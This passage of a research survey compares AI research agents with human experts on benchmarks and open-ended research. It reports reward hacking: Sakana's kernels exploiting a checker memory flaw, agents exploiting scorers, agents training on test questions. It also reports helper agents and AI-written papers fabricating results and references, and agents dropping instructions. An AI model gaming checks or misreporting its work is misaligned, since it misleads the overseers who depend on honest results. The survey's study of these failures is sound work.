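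Other experiments also suggest that reusing validation data does less harm than statisticians might expect. Bertran, Roth and Wu (*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, 2026) let Claude agents search for better models on eight datasets. A new agent that received only a 32-token summary of the winning strategy, and no validation data, could largely reproduce the result. Such a short summary can't contain much about individual validation examples, so the strategy must have been mostly general. But the agents could still overfit when they were given the validation data and told to maximize the score at all costs. In that experiment, the validation result was over 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

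Their validation sets had at least 5,000 examples. With 5,000 examples, 50 attempts and 7 successive improvements, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the validation accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. With 20 examples instead of 5,000, the margin is 74 points, which is too wide to be useful.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) tuned an agent's scaffold using its scores on only 20 mathematics problems. An ordinary search reached a best score of 30% after 26 rounds, and a search guided by a classification of the agent's failures reached 55% after 89. If all 97 designs in the guided search had a true success rate of 30%, the best would still have scored about 57% by luck. A typical design was probably weaker than that, because 30% was the best result in the ordinary search. If the true rate was about 15%, the best of 97 designs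 would have scored about 38% by luck. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but 20 problems are too few to measure how much, and researchers should test the winning design on problems the search never used.

Larger effects are easier to trust. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrote its own scaffold, raised its score from 20% to 50%. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 20%, the best of them would score about 27% on 200 tasks by chance. Luck can't explain the rest of the gain, though the scaffold may have become too specialised for that benchmark.

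### The Sakana correction

Exploiting the scorer can produce much larger false gains than luck can. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models wrote faster kernels for Nvidia chips. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported the company's claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard library. An outside user then found that some of the kernels were bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes a correction in which Sakana confirmed that the system had found a memory flaw in the checking code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologised and began revising its paper.

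Sakana had used KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks, and later audits show how such a flaw can work. KernelBench ran the trusted kernel immediately before the new one, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that looked extremely fast because they did nothing. The checker found a perfect match because their output memory still held the trusted kernel's answer.

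A follow-up study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), found cheating kernels with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that excluding the flawed tasks reduced the average speed-up across 200 tasks from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. This removed about three quarters of the apparent improvement, but a speed-up of 1.49 times would still be valuable if it held up in real use.

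Developers have since tightened the checks. The follow-up study introduced a new benchmark, robust-kbench, because KernelBench tested each kernel on only one input configuration. Stanford's revised version of KernelBench improved the tasks and the tests. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write kernels, added strict rules against tricks such as copying the reference code. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) re-ran each new best kernel on input sizes outside the benchmark and on extreme values. Of the kernels it checked, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed outright.

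The checks still miss some faults. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) inserted faults into 188 working kernels and kept the 7,384 that some valid input could expose. The official KernelBench check missed 16.9% of them, including 78.6% of the faults in numerical precision. Because these faults were artificial, the miss rate doesn't show what share of accepted kernels are wrong. But a search that rewards speed will favour faults that make a kernel faster and escape detection, and lower precision often does both. Agents at the AI company Anthropic have also exploited scorers in research tasks.

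### What the remedies cost

Repeating promising results costs little. In the example with 1,000 ideas, about 88 pass the first test, so repeating only those adds 9% to the cost, but the researchers have to wait for the first result before starting the repeat. They could start both runs together, but they would pay for 1,000 repeats instead of 88.

Larger tests take up more of the saving. About 34 ideas remain after the repeat, or 3.44% of the original 1,000. If each of them then goes through a larger test that costs k times as much as the cheap one, the whole process is cheaper than giving all 1,000 ideas the larger test by a factor of:

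k ÷ (1 + 0.0875 + 0.0344 × k)

The terms in brackets are the average costs per idea of the first test, the repeat and the larger test. The prices and GPU-hours below come from the earlier examples.

| Cheap test | Larger test | Cost advantage before checks (k) | After checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 4,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours | 4 | 3.3 |
| Pretraining, $210 | 3 billion parameters, $3,200 | 15 | 9 |
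| Scaffold on 50 tasks, $163 | 1,250 rollouts, $4,100 | 25 | 13 |
| Timing a kernel, 1 cent | Whole serving system, $60 | 6,000 | 29 |
| Pretraining, $210 | Near-frontier experiment, $9 million | 43,000 | 29 |

The advantage can't exceed a factor of 29 in this example, however cheap the first test is, because 3.44% of the ideas still need the expensive one. That is a large saving, but far smaller than 43,000. The repeat also rejects a fifth of the working ideas that passed the first test, so the cost per improvement found falls by somewhat less than the table suggests.

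Few laboratories would pay about $306 million for 34 separate near-frontier experiments. They can instead test ideas at several intermediate sizes, dropping some at each stage, or combine the remaining ideas in a single large run. The combined run shows whether the changes work together, but not which ones helped. *ArchAgent v2* (2026), an automated search for ways to fetch data before a processor needs it, used a simple form of testing in stages. For single-core designs, it simulated 75 million instructions per candidate during the search and 250 million for each final selection. If 10 of 1,000 candidates reach the longer simulation, the total number of instructions simulated rises by about 3%.

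Held-out tests usually take little compute because only the finalists need them. Running three finalists and the original scaffold on 50 new tasks would cost about $650 at the median SWE-bench price, or 3% of the $22,000 scaffold search, and could confirm a 30-point gain. Confirming a 4-point gain may take 1,250 rollouts per scaffold, which would reduce the standard error of the difference between any two to about 2 percentage points. Those rollouts would cost about $16,400, or 75% of the search.

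Some protections against false positives need no extra computing. Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether each new model beat the best so far, not its score, and the agents did at least as well. Repeating a small test takes little computing, since ten runs of 30 questions require 300 answers, fewer than one pass through MATH-500. Checking for scorer exploits takes more labour, but it too can be limited to the winners. When *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000, it reviewed the fastest Sakana kernel for each of 59 problems and moved to the next fastest only if that one exploited the scorer.

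## Tests of research agents on tasks with a quick score

A fair comparison between an AI agent and human researchers requires many attempts at the same task and a way to score them all. Testers therefore tend to choose tasks that a program can score within minutes. Such tasks exist in all four areas of research, and one experiment can cost from less than a cent to several dollars. In 2024, agents beat experts on these tasks only when time was short. By late 2026, the best agent also beat them in a test that allowed 40 GPU-hours.

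### How agents compared with experts in 2024

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has seven tasks, including speeding up a kernel, fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions, running a scaling-law experiment, and writing a scaffold for programming contests. Each task comes with a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 chips, and a way to measure progress. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They made some progress in 82% of these and matched or beat the designers' solution in 24%.

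The agents used OpenAI's o1-preview or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could divide their time among several attempts, and only the best one counted. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The experts' 32-hour score is the best result among several people who each worked for up to eight hours, so it partly reflects differences between experts.

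Agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of those solutions achieved almost nothing, but a few were very good. This favours agents in a short contest, when a person may still be reading the code.

Newer models are much stronger, though developers' reports can hide this. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, developers reported whether the model reached a score that takes people a certain time to reach, which doesn't show how far the model exceeded it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a more informative comparison on a different set of tasks. It estimates that experts needed only 7% of the compute that o1, the successor to o1-preview, used to reach the same score. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, needed less than half as much compute as the experts.

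### Kernels

Kernel optimization is the cheapest of these tasks to experiment on, since timing a kernel costs less than a cent. Already in 2024, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both found solutions to RE-Bench's kernel task that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a later success with TTT-Discover, a method that continues training a model while it works on a problem. In January 2026, it produced a new version of a kernel from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes. This version was more than 15% faster than the best human one. The engineers who had set the task accepted the result as genuine. They thought it used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better.

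Large speed-ups don't always require such skill. In AlgoTune, a test of speeding up numerical programs, one of the largest gains, 142-fold, came from replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard library of fast routines. A person could have made the same change in an afternoon. The size of a speed-up also depends heavily on how slow the starting code is.

A newer benchmark, AutoLab, includes kernel optimization among longer engineering tasks and records an agent's best verified score as it works. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses AutoLab together with EdgeBench, which has 12-hour tasks, and compares models with one another rather than with people. Across ten task categories, the average score rose from 38.3 out of 100 at an early checkpoint to 44.9 at the end, but the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval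 to 48% in the last. On AutoLab's system-optimization tasks, three of the four models had made at least 91% of their later gains by the time they had used 60% of their budget.

This makes it worthwhile to stop some runs early. Zheng and colleagues devised a rule that uses a run's progress so far to predict further gains, and stops the run when those gains are too small to justify continuing. Applied to recorded runs, the rule saved about a third of the running time and reduced AutoLab scores by 2.4%.

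### The NanoGPT speedrun and the expenditure horizon

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight H100s to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. They can change almost anything else, including the architecture, the optimizer and the code that moves data between chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than 90 seconds in March 2026. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a 90-second run costs about 50 cents.

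In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to estimate an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Human researchers achieve more than the agent with a larger budget and less with a smaller one. The budget covers the agent's tokens, the chips for its experiments, and human labour.

METR first estimated the cost of improvements made by people. Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent about 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8% faster. That is roughly 14 hours for each 1% improvement. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from the code and discussion. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own, so METR scaled them up by 58% to match. METR's final figure was about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

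This price excludes earlier research that inspired some records and the time contributors spent discussing ideas, so the true cost could be considerably higher. It also excludes spending on chips, but the two contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records.

METR then ran six agents, each with a different model, starting from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had access to 32 H100s. The agents could test a change once to see whether it looked promising, then repeat the test eight times to confirm it. Afterwards, METR re-ran the claimed improvements at least 40 times.

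Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks the agents used the chips inefficiently because they always had so many available. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, keeping 32 chips for five days costs $9,600, nearly the whole budget. A better scaffold could therefore make the agents cheaper to run, but METR doubts it would let them find a much larger improvement.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The improvements in their own records were noise and disappeared when METR repeated the tests. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, with a horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, with a horizon of $3,300.

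These gains are about the size of one or two human contributions. At METR's price for human labour, the full $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%. All the human work on the speedrun up to April 2026 cost an estimated $250,000, so an agent that is good value for its first $3,300 has only a small effect on overall progress.

The horizon is very sensitive to the estimated price of human work:

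| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed price changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The evidence that newer models can make real improvements is much stronger than the evidence for any of these dollar figures.

The speedrun's maintainer also reviewed the changes by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and judged about 70% of them good enough to adopt. Those changes provided about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked a faster way to load the data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each training step. He rejected another GPT-5.5 change, which stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. That saves time near the speedrun's target loss but is unlikely to help anyone training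 a different model. Most of GPT-5.5's roughly 650 variants were combinations of settings.

The starting record also affects the result. The 78th record already included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy ones for the agents to find. But when METR started earlier runs from a November 2024 record, it found that models recalled later records from their training data.

### Whole models in 10 to 24 hours

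On MLE-bench's data-science competitions, the AIRA2 agents described earlier beat 81.5% of human competitors on average after 24 hours. Post-training a language model is harder. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent one of four pretrained models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one H100 and ten hours. The agent had to make the model as good as possible at one of seven tests, which covered mathematics, science questions, programming, function calling (using software tools in the correct format), creative writing and health advice. It could search the web for data and choose any training method. Each of the 28 combinations of model and test cost up to $30 in chip time.

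In March 2026, the best agent on *PostTrainBench* was Claude Code with Opus 4.6, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions post-trained by their developers scored 51.1%. A later version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports 32.9% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 under the same rules. That score closes about 58% of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6.

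The early results are less impressive than they look, because the untrained models often failed only because they answered in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues included a few worked examples in the prompt, the untrained models scored 18.1%. Opus 4.6's lead over that score came entirely from function calling, where it scored 75.9% and the prompted models scored 1.7%. It did slightly worse than the prompted models on the other six tests combined. Opus 4.8 beat the prompted models on all seven tests, so its gains are better evidence of useful training.

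Agents sometimes beat the official version of a model on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had the advantage of being able to improve this one score at the expense of other abilities, while Google wanted a model that could do many things. But the agent had only ten GPU-hours, while official post-training uses thousands.

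One run shows how few experiments fit into that time. Opus 4.5 was training Gemma-3-4B to write programs, starting with about 203,000 examples. The command timed out after nearly six hours, with training only 38% complete. The agent started again with 20,000 examples and scored 28.7%, then used most of the remaining time for another attempt, which scored 37.3%. Its wrong guess about running time used up more than half the time budget, whereas the same mistake in kernel work would have wasted seconds.

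Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained. Rank and colleagues used a language model to detect such cases and gave those runs the untrained model's score.

### Measuring the choice of experiments

In the tests above, a skilled programmer with poor ideas might beat a better researcher who writes code slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to separate research skill from programming skill. In TasteVal, the AI model being tested chooses the experiments and interprets the results, but a second agent, always using Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Human experts work through the same coding agent, which isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

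The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, pretraining and fine-tuning language models, and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn have kept the details secret so that the tasks don't end up in training data. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 and 120 hours of calendar time. The researcher sees validation scores while working, and the final result comes from separate test data.

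Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. They paid the experts to review the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

They report the result as a compute multiplier:

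compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score ÷ model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

The comparison uses the final score of whichever did worse, the expert or the model. If the expert finishes with the lower score after 40 hours and the model reached that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes with the lower score after 40 hours and the expert reached that score after 10, the multiplier is 0.25. Older models are too far below the experts to compare directly, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimated their multipliers using intermediate models.

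Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and results differed greatly between them. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The difference was mostly due to salaries. The multiplier applies to running time on one chip. It doesn't show that Opus 5.5 could match an expert with twice as many chips, because experiments run at the same time can't build on one another's results.

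Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The two rates can differ this much because scores tend to rise slowly late in an attempt, so a model that is slightly better throughout can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. The three-month figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the quality of the results is improving.

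Experts still handled noise better. The strongest first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 final submissions by the AI models, as well as the experts' submissions. It found no component that was new to the literature in either group. Most of the experts' submissions combined known methods, as did most of the stronger AI submissions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for invention, so this result doesn't show that people are more inventive.

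Better predictions could reduce the number of experiments needed. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of guessing the previous score and the estimated limit set by random variation. Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 5.0 think for longer while experiments ran. This cost 53% more, and its multiplier rose by an estimated factor of 1.38, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no improvement.

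The table gives the main comparisons. RE-Bench comes first because its tasks are so varied, and the others follow roughly in order of the cost of an experiment.

| Test | Task | Budget per attempt | Human comparison | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven engineering tasks | 2–32 hours in total | 61 experts | Agents ahead at 2 hours, experts at 8 and 32 | 2024 |
| RE-Bench kernel task | Speed up a kernel | 8 hours per expert | 9 experts | Two models beat all nine | 2024 |
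| NanoGPT speedrun | Train a small model faster | $10,000 | $2,500 of labour per 1% | Horizons of $0–3,300 | July 2026 |
| MLE-bench | Data-science competitions | 24 hours | Past competitors | Agents beat 81.5% of them | 2026 |
| PostTrainBench | Post-train a small model | 10 GPU-hours | Developers' own versions | 32.9% against 51.1% | 2026 |
| TasteVal | Choose experiments | 40 GPU-hours | Best of at least two experts | Multiplier of 2.3 | October 2026 |

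### Why agents start fast and level off

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, compare research to picking apples. An agent is like a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the lower branches. A person is slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples, or possible improvements, that remain is:

share remaining = λ × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. The first term covers the improvements that both people and agents can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

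Suppose half the improvements are within the agent's reach and it finds them five times as fast per dollar as people do. If people find improvements at a rate of 1 per $10,000 in this formula, $2,000 spent on the agent finds 32% of all the improvements, while the same amount spent on people finds 18%. With $20,000, the agent finds 50% and people find 86%. They find equal shares at about $6,600, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. Running the same agent again after it has spent $20,000 finds almost nothing new, because it has already found nearly everything it can reach.

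Using the agent all the way to its horizon would waste money. In this example, once the agent has cost about $2,800, the next dollar is better spent on people. By then the agent has found 37.5% of the improvements, which would have cost about $4,700 in human labour, so it has saved about $1,900.

The model also explains why an agent's horizon depends on who worked on the problem before. Earlier human work uses up both easy and hard improvements, while earlier agents use up only the easy ones. A new AI model that can find harder improvements brings another burst of progress, which then fades. If those improvements also help to build the next AI model, progress can sustain itself, but only if enough of the remaining improvements are just slightly too hard for the current one.

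The pattern fits RE-Bench and much of the speedrun evidence, but the ceiling probably isn't fixed, as newer models seem to level off later. In METR's speedrun tests, the newer models kept gaining roughly the same amount with each doubling of spending, well into the thousands of dollars. In TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving after 30 of the 40 GPU-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Cunningham and Shetty's own estimates of how far agents could get in March 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work.

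They also suggest that pretraining has relatively few low apples, because feedback is slow and it is expensive to find out whether a change works at scale. Prompts and scaffolds should have more, since agents can test many variations cheaply. They describe this as a heuristic, and it combines two separate problems. An agent may be unable to think of a good pretraining idea, which means a smaller λ, or it may think of one but be unable to afford the test, which means a lower r_A. A more capable agent helps with the first problem, but helps with the second only if it can choose better experiments. Their mathematical model treats progress as a matter of thinking and leaves out shortages of research compute.

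### What a quick score leaves out

These tests give the agent a clear goal and usually a reliable measure of progress, whereas researchers often have to work out how to measure success themselves. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that withheld the validation data and the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt these versions, so the experts' results might have fallen too. Opus 5.0 often built its own test from public datasets that resembled what it predicted the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on part of the training data it was given, and those results often predicted the final score badly.

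The testers also choose the problem, so none of the tests measures whether an agent would notice that a question is unimportant, or abandon a project after a month because another looked more promising. Work that scores high on one test can be much less useful than the score suggests. The models that agents trained in PostTrainBench had to do well at only one thing, and the speedrun's maintainer thought many of the agents' changes would be of little use for other models.

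The experiments are also much smaller than those in pretraining research. One speedrun attempt takes about 0.2 GPU-hours, while a near-frontier experiment takes about 3.5 million. TasteVal's tasks need only one H100, and scoring typically takes less than 10 minutes. Trying 650 variants once each costs about $310 in the speedrun, but would cost about $137,000 at the pretraining experiment's $210 per run. Re-running a result 40 times, as METR did, would cost $19 for the speedrun and $8,400 for the pretraining experiment. An agent that succeeds by trying many small changes may therefore do much worse where each test is expensive. TasteVal eases this concern somewhat because it rewards agents for using less compute.

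Some of the omissions make agents look worse than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to improve the scaffold, and their agents spent about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Agents might do considerably better with equal spending. But they are cheaper almost entirely because their labour costs less, and this advantage matters less as experiments become more expensive. If each attempt in TasteVal also needed $1 million of computing, an expert's attempt would cost less than 1% more than Opus 5.5's.

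## Tests of research agents on open-ended research

In open-ended research, such as a study of a model's personality, the researcher has to decide what to measure, when to stop and whether a result matters. A program can time a kernel, but it can't check whether such a study has answered its question. Agents have done much worse on this kind of work than on tasks that can be scored quickly, although one AI-written paper did get through a first round of conference review.

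### Slow feedback from cheap experiments

A single experiment in open-ended research can be quick and cheap. In one of the tests described below, an agent repeated a finding on several models. Each repeat took about 7 GPU-hours, which costs $18 at the earlier price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. The result shows whether a particular measurement came out as expected. The researcher doesn't learn whether the project was worth doing until much later, when other experts can examine a complete argument. If each project takes four months, the researcher learns this only three times a year, however fast the individual experiments are.

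Judging an idea before testing it would save much of this time. But Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) write in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* that even expert researchers acquire this skill only through substantial experience.

Negative results are especially hard to interpret, because either the idea or the experiment may be at fault. Suppose one idea in ten works, and a test wrongly passes 5% of useless ideas. If the test is small and detects only 30% of working ideas, an idea that fails it has a 7.6% chance of working. If six ideas fail, there is a 38% chance that at least one of them works. With a test that detects 80% of working ideas, that chance falls to 13%. The researcher has to decide whether to pay for the better test or move on to another idea.

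### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or looked them up. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference.

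The first question was about the "personas", or characters, that language models adopt, and how far developers can control them. The second was how to build a detector that warns when new data differ from the examples a tabular foundation model is working from. Tabular foundation models are pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on tokens, separate credits for GPUs, and web access. It could check its spending and the time left, delegate work to other agents, and request AI reviews of its drafts. People intervened three times: to fix a fault in the scaffold, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for clearer writing.

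The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and 9 of the 11 who answered had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the detector paper 1. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but objected to the choice of data and experiments, the reasoning and the dense writing. The agents had relied mostly on small sets of hand-picked or artificial examples. The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

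### Where the agents went wrong

The agents made their most damaging decisions early. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on one method after 5 hours. The detector agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It did not change direction after that, and wrote a paper about its negative result. The example of six small tests shows why it was premature to reject all six approaches so soon.

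In fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, not by returning to the larger question. One human reviewer observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

The agents also left more than half of their token budgets unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use what remained. The personas agent spent just over a third and the detector agent about 41%. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had a poor sense of how much they could do in an hour. As the run went on, the agents stopped following instructions about exploration time, outside reviews and length. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

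The agents were at least honest about their results. They dropped attractive claims that the data contradicted, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a helper invented or misreported results.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether the scaffold had caused the first agent's mistakes. The new agent improved on the first by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but otherwise made many of the same mistakes. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and began testing a promising one at larger scale only after spending most of the money.

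Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers were co-authors of the study and knew that an AI had written the work. They had already answered the same questions in their own way, spending months on their own papers and using far more GPU time than the agents. The OpenClaw fault forced 14 restarts in the detector run and 5 in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, which could have affected the study. These problems make the exact scores unreliable, but they are less likely to explain the rejections, because the agents' own reviewer had found many of the same faults.

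### A larger set of papers on one chip

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers many more papers in less depth. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117, and chose their own questions within each topic. The agents had one RTX A6000, a workstation chip, for the eight topics that needed a GPU. The papers cost an average of about $9 each.

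An AI reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave human submissions to ICLR, another leading conference. But this reviewer could barely tell good papers from bad ones. Its average scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by 0.25 points, while the human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52. It was also the most lenient of the AI reviewers in the Kirgis study, where both agents gave its favourable opinion too much weight.

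Scores fell when AI reviewers could also see the code and logs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then inspected every paper themselves and judged that none was good enough for a top conference. They called a paper underpowered if its experiments were too limited, for example with only one small dataset or a single random seed.

| Agent | Paper didn't match the code or results | Fabricated or incorrect references | Underpowered experiments | Experiments departed from the plan | Hours per paper |
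|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% | 13.0 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% | 6.8 |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% | 4.1 |

Codex was the most reliable, but it often described its work as a pilot study and stopped there. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues reran the eight GPU topics with Codex on H100s to test whether the chip was limiting the agents. (They mention one H100 in one place and eight in another.) The average score from the reviewers who could see the code fell from 4.51 to 4.26, with no consistent improvement across topics. They concluded that the bottleneck was the agent's experimental design rather than computing power.

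This conclusion is reasonable for Codex on these tasks. The drop may be due to chance. If scores vary between papers as much as Codex's text-only scores did, the difference between the average scores of two sets of 24 papers has a standard error of about 0.25. Codex may also have been the agent least likely to benefit, because its experiments were underpowered about as often on topics that needed no GPU (40%) as on those that did (42%). For Claude Code, the figures were 13% and 33%, so a better chip might have helped it more.

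The rerun is also weak evidence about whether computing power limits AI research in general. All of these projects were small, and faster chips are of little use to an agent that doesn't plan larger experiments. An agent with better judgment might soon need more chips than it has. Unlike Codex, a laboratory whose researchers already have more good ideas than they can test could benefit from more computing power.

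### Rediscovering a training method

InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, gives an agent an open-ended search and measures the result numerically. It tests whether the agent can discover a training method as good as one that people recently published and that the agent's model has never seen. In the first version, the published method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agent can succeed with any method that improves performance as much as SDPO does.

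Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, even though agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. They warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", which also applies to the fabricated results in the 117 papers.

Owen and Bye call these results early, and the comparison is with only one human innovation, SDPO, which was chosen after it had succeeded. Most researchers who try to improve a training method probably don't find anything as good, so an agent could fall well short of SDPO and still match a typical researcher. Giving several experts the same budget and starting point would show how far behind them the agents are.

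### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

The best-known success in open-ended research came from the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop, where the reviewers didn't know which papers an AI had written. One scored above the acceptance threshold in the first round of review, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

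The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with about 32% for ICLR's main conference. At the workshop's rate, three average submissions would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and about two would be accepted on average. One acceptance in three therefore doesn't show that the system was better than the average entrant, though three papers are too few to show that it was worse.

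Autoscience, a competitor, also pointed out that the paper hadn't gone through meta-review, where a senior reviewer assesses the reviews, and that the workshop focused on negative results. Such a workshop would suit agents like those in the Kirgis study, which fell back on negative findings when their first ideas failed. *Autoscience claims first AI peer-reviewed paper via 'Carl'* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Autoscience's own system had three of four workshop submissions accepted.

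Peer review is also inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The AI Scientist's result is still evidence that an agent can complete a research project and write an acceptable account of it. But its developers didn't have to answer a question someone else had chosen, and the standard was lower than at the main conference.

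### Costly experiments, long tasks or missing judgment

Agents might fail at open-ended research because experiments cost too much, projects last too long, or the agents make poor decisions about what to do. Each cause would need a different remedy, but the published tests only partly distinguish between them.

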